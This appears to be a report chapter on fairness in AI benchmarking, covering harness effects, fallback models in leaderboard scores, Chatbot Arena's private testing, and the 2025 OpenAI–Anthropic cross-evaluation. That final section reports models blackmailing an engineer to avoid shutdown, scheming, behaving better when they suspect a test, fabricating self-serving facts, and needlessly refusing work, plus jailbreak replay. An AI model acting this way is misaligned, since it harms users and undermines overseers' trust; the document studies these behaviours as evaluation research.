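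The developer's own service would be a natural reference, but using it means sending the questions to one of the companies under test, which is awkward for a held-out benchmark. A tester can avoid this by running open-weight models on its own machines, as CAISI does. An easier precaution is not to publish bad data. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a composite of benchmarks, retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results distorted by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, though retries do not help when an answer arrives on time but is cut short.

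### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

The harness results are harder to interpret, because other careful tests have found almost no effect. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in one of two general harnesses. In ReAct, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every step, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the best-rated action.

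Sceptics asked whether models would do much better in the products that developers built around them, so in February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It compared the results with earlier ones for Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences could be chance. This method treats the tasks in the test as a sample from all the tasks METR might have chosen. A computer repeatedly draws a new set of results at random from the original set, with some results repeated and others left out, then recalculates both time horizons and records which harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that GPT-5 did worse in OpenAI's own product, but the usual threshold for statistical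 significance is below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

METR gave Opus 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million in every harness. The products might use tokens faster, so these budgets could have been too small to show any advantage they had. To check, METR calculated what each score would have been with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. Opus's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

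According to a footnote in METR's write-up, preliminary measurements suggest that Opus does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. This matters more for comparing rivals than the main result does. If it is right, using the same general harness for both models would favour one of them, whichever harness METR picked. METR used a different one for each, which is closer to equal elicitation than to identical treatment. This also set a demanding standard for the two products, since each had to beat the general harness that seems to suit its model better.

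### Why both findings can be right

Epoch AI reported the widest gap among several harnesses, while METR compared pairs that both worked well. A bad harness can lower a model's score substantially even if good ones produce similar scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's entries on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, range from 33.9% in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex. Different teams submitted those entries, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. The gap is consistent with METR's finding that Codex is no better than Triframe.

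METR's test was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. METR describes its connections to the two products as "rough around the edges" and doubts only that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex would more than double the time horizon. An improvement well short of doubling could still add several points to a score on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified.

Most harness comparisons ignore how much results vary by chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode, then repeated many of the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another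 in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant if the second run had been the only one.

No harness was best across the seven models, but the choice of harness made a large difference for some of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, probably because of length limits, as with the hosts. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit improved the results, but the improvement could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Such effects largely cancel when averaged over many models, but they can distort a comparison between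 two.

Liu and Han's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a competitor, HY4-Preview, show how this could change which model ranks higher. Each cell gives how many of the 45 hardest tasks the model solved in the first and second runs.

| Harness, the same for both models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24, 23 | 23, 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 21, 20 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 27, 27 | 21, 24 |

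The models are level in Claude Code, HY4-Preview leads in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek leads in OpenCode. Both models were tested in the same way in each row. The leads average only four or five tasks out of 45, which is too few to establish a difference, so this is more an illustration than a finding. Still, it gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's advice that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks, and neither harness was consistently better.

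The quality of the connection between harness and benchmark can matter more than the harness itself. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Internet access is another hidden difference. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. Harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own in February 2026, according to a note on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a score from before the upgrade is not comparable with a rival's score from after it.

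### Two smaller comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model attempted each task once in each harness. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Only MiniMax's eight-point difference came close to being distinguishable from chance.

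The paper's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved. Goose probably counts tokens differently, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause, although they consider the result robust. Their figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. Harnesses normally resend their instructions and the conversation so far at every step, and Liu and Han found that the instructions alone take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which is about as small as harnesses get. The gap is also far larger than the largest difference in cost that Liu and Han found, which was fourfold. Giving two rivals the same token budget treats them equally only if both harnesses count tokens in the same way.

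*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest accuracy gap in a planned comparison. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace tested five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, using three harnesses. The first was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before doing anything. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points.

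The 28-point figure depends on how Starace treated errors. About a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two more elaborate harnesses failed, nearly all because of a fault in how Anthropic's service reported problems with fetching web pages. Excluding the failed attempts gives 28 points, while counting them as wrong gives 14. He prefers the larger figure, which is reasonable unless the fault mostly affected questions that Opus would have got wrong anyway.

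Starace acknowledges that the ReAct harness also came with different tools, including a full web browser where the others had a search function. The two harnesses that shared a set of tools helped Opus by almost the same amount, so the tools may explain much of its gap. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence that a harness's structure matters. On the easier questions it scored only 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, clearly worse than in either of the other harnesses, one of which had the same tools. On the harder questions Opus gained at least as much as Haiku did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. He switched reasoning off for every model to save money, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

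### When one entry contains two models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screen prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the prompts that the filters flag. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal instead, unless they turn this fallback on. Testers therefore have to decide what to do when the product itself switches models.

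Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested Fable 5 before release, turned on the fallback to Opus. It ranked Fable 5 first on its index with 64.9, nearly five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and disclosed that about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus.

The objection is that Fable 5's entry pools the work of two models, while its competitors have to answer every question alone. An open-weight model is a single set of weights, with no second model to take over if it fails on a question. Closed rivals may be at a disadvantage too, because Fable 5's blocked questions went to another strong model. Artificial Analysis says in its current methodology that a proprietary model's score may fall if every service offering it blocks a question, although it considers the effect immaterial.

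By a rough calculation, the choice could have affected which model came first. If Opus got about 60% of the diverted tasks right, and each task counted equally, scoring them all as failures would lower Fable 5's score by about five points, roughly its lead. The index weights its tests unequally, so the actual drop could be much larger or smaller.

The argument for the listing is that customers who use the fallback receive this mixture of answers, so scoring refusals as failures would mislead them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published results both ways. Counting refusals as failures lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the rank from second to 94th. The lower result does not reflect what users of Anthropic's apps would have experienced. The fallback is also the weaker of the two models, so it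 probably does not raise the entry's score above what Fable 5 could achieve unfiltered. A company that builds on an open-weight model can also add a second model, and a leaderboard could test the combination as a product.

The blended score is a fair measure of Anthropic's service with the fallback on, but not of Fable 5's ability in biology, because Fable 5 may not have answered the biology questions. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, which could make the score outdated even as a measure of the service.

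Testers can report enough for readers to judge either claim. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from the roughly 35% that it had refused and that were diverted to another model. This required searching Claude Code's logs, because the answers did not show which model had written them. On the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the diverted tasks included, the figures were 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

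The practice has continued with later models. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback in September 2026 and reported that other Claude models produced about 4% of the output. The share varied widely between subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives scores both ways. Counting every task with help from another model as a failure lowers the company's overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%. On one of its tests, SRE Bench, the score drops from 22.90% to 10.69%, because another Claude model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

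## Private testing and unequal data on Chatbot Arena

Giving two models the same test is still unequal treatment if one developer can take it many times and publish only the best result. In 2025, critics accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this. University researchers launched the site, a public leaderboard, in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

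### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The leaderboard instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength β_i, and the chance that voters prefer model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Chatbot Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then multiplies them by about 174 and adds 1,000 to get points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%.

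Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at roughly 347/√n points after n votes between well-matched models, which is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how people judge the model. Selective publication breaks this assumption. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so a developer that publishes only its highest score tends to publish one that luck has raised.

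Suppose a developer privately tests 27 variants of a model, all truly worth 1,300 points, and measures each with an independent standard error of 10 points. The 27 scores will average about 1,300. But the largest of 27 normally distributed errors is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the published score will be about 1,320. A rival with an equally good model and only one test has a 1 in 28 chance of scoring higher. Even if the rival's model is truly 10 points better, it will on average appear 10 points behind. (The paper's own formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N the number of variants, gives 26 points here. It is an approximation that runs too high for small N.)

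### The private tests

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The site's public data left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, prompting the models to state their identity. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

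A model's description of its own origin is not fully reliable. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Llama 4 was a family of models, so the 27 variants were not necessarily 27 attempts at one leaderboard entry. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they could not calculate how many points Meta gained, if any.

The research team ran its own small test with models from Cohere, a developer that employed eight of the paper's 13 authors and had models on the leaderboard. The team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

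### Llama 4's leaderboard version

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its label included "Experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When they tried the released model, they noticed it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

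In a statement on the episode, reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena faulted Meta for not making clear that the ranked version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers being judged, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

This is a worse failure of parity than a score inflated by chance, which more votes would eventually correct. Here, more votes would only have produced a more precise score for a different model from the one people could download.

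### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomes some of the paper's recommendations and disputes most of its findings, including how much private testing raises a model's score. An early version of the paper included a simulation in which the gain was 100 points or more. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points.

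The objection was fair. The revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives 100 points for ten. The two sides nearly agree about identical variants, since an exact calculation for LMArena's case gives a gain of 14 points and the paper's formula gives 18. The gain would be larger with fewer votes, at about 25 points for 50 variants with 1,000 votes each.

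The paper's higher figures come from assuming that the variants differ in quality, as they usually would. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that the gain from these real differences is legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the true strengths of the 27 variants in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top score will be about 45 points above the family's average, of which about 36 points are real and 9 are luck. Real differences therefore increase the total gain but reduce the misleading part that is due to luck.

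LMArena is therefore right that much of the gain may be real. But the gain is in pleasing Arena's voters, and the chosen variant may not be better at anything else. The developer also found that variant using feedback that a rival testing only one variant did not have.

LMArena adds that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. This is true, but it can take a while if the old votes still count. In the first example, 1,200 new votes would halve the 20-point bias, and 10,800 new votes in total would reduce it to 2 points. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the bias immediately.

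LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies of Aya Vision overlap, so the 17-point gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, and the paper's argument depends on it. Noise does no systematic harm when every score is published, but a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one gains an advantage from it.

The paper also accuses the site of an "unstated policy" of letting selected developers test many variants. LMArena replies that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, updated them that May. The updated version allows anonymous tests, with results sent privately to developers, who may withdraw a model, but it does not mention testing several variants at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may do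 so.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger ones submit more because they build more models. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that Cohere had access by then, but weaker evidence of equal treatment earlier, because Cohere says it ran no private tests before the study and learned of the practice only after contacting the organisers in November 2024. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena has not shown that it told all developers about private testing, and those that did not know about it could not benefit from it.

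### Who gets the data

Each vote also produces data that a developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models badly understated the role of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they cover different categories. The paper counts 41 models with permissive licences as open-source, separately from other open models, and gives them 8.9%. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

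Private variants account for some of the inequality because each one collects prompts. The site also showed some models far more often than others. At their peaks, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of a day's sampled comparisons, against 3.3% for the developer Reka. These rates are approximate because each daily sample contained only 100 to 200 comparisons. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. That is reasonable for a free chat service, but it gives the leaders more data to help them stay ahead. Hosting adds to the inequality because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on another company's machines may have to request a 20% sample.

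To test how much such data help, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
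|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's "112%" gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. LMArena correctly objects that the experiment does not show a gain of that size on the leaderboard, because it used a fixed test judged by a model instead of human votes. The researchers reply in effect that ArenaHard rankings correlate 98.6% with the leaderboard's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on the site's own data. The experiment also does not show that any company trained this way, or how much a developer with plenty of Arena data would gain from more.

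It shows that the data can raise performance on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge. Prompts also repeat, which makes the data more useful for predicting future tests. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Retiring models can also distort the rankings. By the paper's count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. The Bradley-Terry ranking model assumes that conditions stay the same, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired model that was good at those languages could not benefit from the change. In a simulation with four invented models, removing one halfway through changed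 the whole ranking. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that such an error is possible but not how large it was in practice.

### The rules since 2025

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several changes to the site since the dispute. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to comparisons that occur often, so that frequently shown models no longer dominate the calculation. In September 2025, it added a "preliminary" label for models that had been tested anonymously before release. In May 2026, it corrected one new source of votes for the advantage a model gained when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

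None of these changes stops a developer from testing many variants and publishing one. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly permits this. The table compares the policy with the paper's five recommendations.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result, with no withdrawals | Developers receive private results and may withdraw a model |
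| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No number, only the limits of the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

The "preliminary" label is broader and vaguer than LMArena's original proposal, which would have required 2,000 new votes after release only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label now applies after any anonymous test and stays until the model has "enough" new votes. It does not show how many variants the developer tried, which readers would need to know to estimate the bias.

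The rules are stricter on the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer that wants a score before its model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for the ranked model. The current policy no longer mentions this option.

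Arena's funding has changed even more. In 2024 it relied on unconditional gifts, but it now sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. The Next Web (2026) reported that annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June, and in October the company raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of the developers Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it has affected a score.

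In October 2026 the same company launched a safety ranking, the Alignment Index, which scores AI agents on unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. If developers can test private variants for this index too, they could publish only the variant that happened to score best.

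## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models. Each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The two reports are OpenAI (2025) and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company lists ways it treated its rival's models differently from its own, and both warn against precise comparisons.

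The exchange covered four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models that answer straight away, while its o3 and o4-mini reason first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 can do either. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies reached the other's models through its API, the connection that outside software uses, so the results do not describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. Each also relaxed some of its external safeguards so that filters would not block the tests. Both reports say "some", so the two companies may not have relaxed theirs equally. They exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings about how to use either company's models, according to Bowman and colleagues. This was a sensible precaution because each company knows best how to set up its own model, but it also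 gave each a chance to object to unflattering results.

### What each company ran

Anthropic's main test used an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful. Anthropic gave it 250 starting instructions, and for each one the agent invented a scenario, played the user and made up the results of any tools the model being tested tried to use. In one conversation, the agent posed as a partner in a wealth management firm that wanted to earn more in fees. GPT-4.1 went along with this and proposed putting 55% of a 68-year-old widow's savings into shares, including highly leveraged funds.

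Claude Opus 4 then judged each conversation on traits such as cooperation with misuse. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 of them by the target, and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. Anthropic also ran a second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose its own ways to test the target. Separately, it ran a set of hand-built scenarios that included blackmail.

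OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. Some checked whether a model puts its operator's instructions above a user's, and others covered jailbreaks and factual errors. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research on 13 simulated tasks designed to elicit scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor. It ran each task 100 times per model.

The two companies brought different tests, so neither report directly replicates a result in the other.

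### Unequal conditions

Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only harness that it had built and optimised for Claude. Developers' APIs normally provide a dedicated channel for tool use, but this harness required the model to write its tool calls as ordinary text between special tags. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of all transcripts, and in a somewhat larger share of those that involved tools. The model typically wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without doing so. Birch's garbled commands in the earlier invented example were the same kind of failure.

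Bowman and colleagues do not think the errors affected the results on misuse or sycophancy (agreeing with users or praising them too much) very much. The errors matter more in scenarios about deception and self-preservation, where a model may do no harm only because it cannot use the tools. Anthropic published no scores for those scenarios, mainly because its auditor and judge also struggled with them.

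The harness did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so in a long conversation o3 had access to its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

Anthropic ran its own models with reasoning (which it calls extended thinking) switched off, while OpenAI usually left it on, so readers cannot merge the two reports' scores into one ranking. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that switching reasoning off put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. When OpenAI tried both settings, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models resisted better with it off.

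OpenAI made one change for fairness that put its own models at a disadvantage. Its API lets customers give standing instructions in a system message or a separate developer message. Claude has no equivalent of the developer message, so OpenAI left the developer-message versions of its tests out of the comparison. In one of these tests, the model acts as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer. With the developer message included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75.

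This treats the models identically but doesn't draw out each one's best performance equally well. A company building a tutor on GPT-4.1 would presumably use whichever channel worked better, so the dropped scores are the ones it would care about. OpenAI at least mentioned them, so readers can choose the comparison that suits their purpose.

### Attacks found on one company's models

To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI had human red-teamers work with particular OpenAI models until they found sequences of messages that made a model disobey its system message. OpenAI then replayed exactly the same user messages to the other models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did best, slightly ahead of o3.

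Replaying attacks in this way is biased against the model they were collected from. Suppose Alder and Birch are each vulnerable to 100 attacks, and 40 of these work on both. Red-teamers who study only Alder collect the 100 attacks that work on it. When they replay these attacks, Alder fails 100 times and Birch fails 40 times, although the two are equally robust. The collection is missing the 60 attacks that work only on Birch.

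A replayed conversation also cannot adapt to Claude's answers. A red-teamer's fourth message may respond to something that an OpenAI model said in its third answer but Claude did not. Someone attacking Claude directly would have noticed and changed tactics.

Both effects favour Claude, and OpenAI says it expected Claude to do well for this reason. It is less clear how much they count against o3. If the red-teamers found their attacks on an older model, o3 also faced attacks that were found on a different model. OpenAI also publishes results on this test when it releases models, so it has had time and a motive to fix the weaknesses the test exposes. A fairer version would have red-teamers spend equal time on each model and then run all the attacks they found against both. In the example, this would give 160 attacks, of which 100 would work on Alder and 100 on Birch.

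Several other tests have the same problem. OpenAI developed almost all of the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. It also used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for ChatGPT. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenario around known faults in Claude. Other things being equal, a test designed around the tester's own models should make the rival look better.

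### Grading and blinding

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or putting it into the past tense. An automated grader rated how harmful each answer was. The reported score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, and a score of 1 means even those were harmless.

On this measure the Claude models came slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away families, old people and disabled people without saying so. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as successful resistance, but counted Opus 4's list of lawful ways to screen tenants as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude,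 so its false positive rate, as used in the Microsoft researchers' formula, differed between the rivals.

The scoring method amplified these mistakes. Sixty questions in 20 versions make 1,200 attempts, and the score depends on the worst 10%, or 120. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the grader wrongly gave 2% of its answers the maximum harm rating, those 24 answers would all fall among the worst 120. The score would drop from 1 to 0.8, whereas an average over all 1,200 attempts would drop only to 0.98.

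OpenAI's conclusion is based on its reviewers' impression rather than a recalculated score, but it is more credible because it favours a competitor. Some of the gap may be real, since OpenAI found o3 more resistant to questions in the past tense. But its example is a question about how people promoted racism in the past. Claude answered with a list that included segregation laws and pseudoscience, and explained why it is useful to recognise such tactics. Whether this answer is harmful depends on whose rules apply, and OpenAI chose the 60 questions to cover areas that its own policies prohibit.

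Anthropic had a more obvious conflict of interest because its judge, Claude Opus 4, was also one of the models under test. To address this, Anthropic did not tell the judge which model it was scoring, though in rare cases the model identified itself. Without that information, the judge cannot score a model differently because of who made it, or read an ambiguous answer more charitably because the model has a good reputation.

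Blinding does not remove the judge's bias, because a model may favour or disfavour its own answers without being told which they are, as Yang and colleagues found. Opus 4 has presumably also learned Anthropic's view of when caution becomes excessive, so another Claude model could be rated well simply for following the same standard. This matters most for the results on needless refusals, where the judge gave high scores for needless refusal to about 4% of o3's transcripts and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. A judge from OpenAI might have rated some of o3's refusals as reasonable, though probably not the one Anthropic describes, in which o3 would not even review a requirements document.

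That conversation also shows how blinding can fail. According to Claude's summary, the scenario took place in OpenAI's internal development environment, so a judge could have guessed the developer from the setting. Blinding the judge also has no effect on the earlier stages of the test, in which a Claude agent wrote the scenarios and played the user. The agent may have been better at provoking some models than others.

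Anthropic could have measured the remaining bias by asking people, or a judge from another company, to grade a sample of each model's transcripts. Bowman and colleagues consider the automated scores most dependable for serious misuse. They warn that the absolute values mean nothing, because they depend heavily on what the auditor was told to look for in its 250 starting instructions.

### The blackmail rates

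In the best-known of Anthropic's hand-built scenarios, a model is about to be shut down and replaced, and can threaten to expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 80%. Bowman and colleagues give rates of 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. If these figures were compared directly, o4-mini would look almost a hundred times as safe as Opus 4.

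Anthropic had to modify the scenario before it could evaluate o3 and o4-mini, so their low rates could be due to the models, the modifications or both. Anthropic states that these rates are not directly comparable with the others. Running Opus 4 in the modified scenario would help to separate these effects. If its rate also fell to about 10%, the modifications would explain most of the gap.

The rates also leave out other kinds of misconduct. Models that did not blackmail anyone often did something else wrong, and Anthropic recorded cases in which o3 made up facts that served its own interests. The rates may also depend on whether a model suspects it is being tested. In the original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. In OpenAI's scheming tasks, both Opus 4 and o3 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

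Bowman and colleagues recommend using these scenarios to show that models will do such things under some prompts, not to measure how likely each model is to do them.

### Did each company favour itself?

The table gives the main results alongside the feature of each test most likely to have affected the comparison.

| Test | Tester | Result | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | o3 and Sonnet 4 similarly cautious, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much less so | Claude as auditor and judge |
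| Sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 best, some problems in all the others | Claude as auditor and judge |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | Rare in all models, most common in o3 | Claude as auditor and judge |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | Attacks found on OpenAI's models |
| Disguised harmful questions | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | More grader errors on Claude |
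| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 best, o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning worst | Tasks developed on OpenAI's models |

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the right instructions. OpenAI found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models.

A good result is more trustworthy when the test was probably biased against the model. o3 did well on misuse and sycophancy even though the harness was built for Claude, a Claude model judged the results, and o3 had no access to its earlier reasoning, so its scores are hard to attribute to favouritism. Claude's lead on conflicting instructions is weaker evidence because the replayed attacks probably helped it. The best-supported finding is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Anthropic found this in long conversations,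 and OpenAI found the same weakness in its own jailbreak test, by a margin too wide for grader errors to explain.

Other findings are less consistent. Anthropic reports in its summary that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Claude or better, but later reports that o4-mini was worse on many measures, including misuse. When Anthropic used its second auditing agent, which tried many short conversations instead of a few long ones, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

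Each company also found that its rival's models refused too much. Anthropic found that o3 refused harmless work, and OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions when they had no web access. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's models got more questions right but also more wrong, and the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

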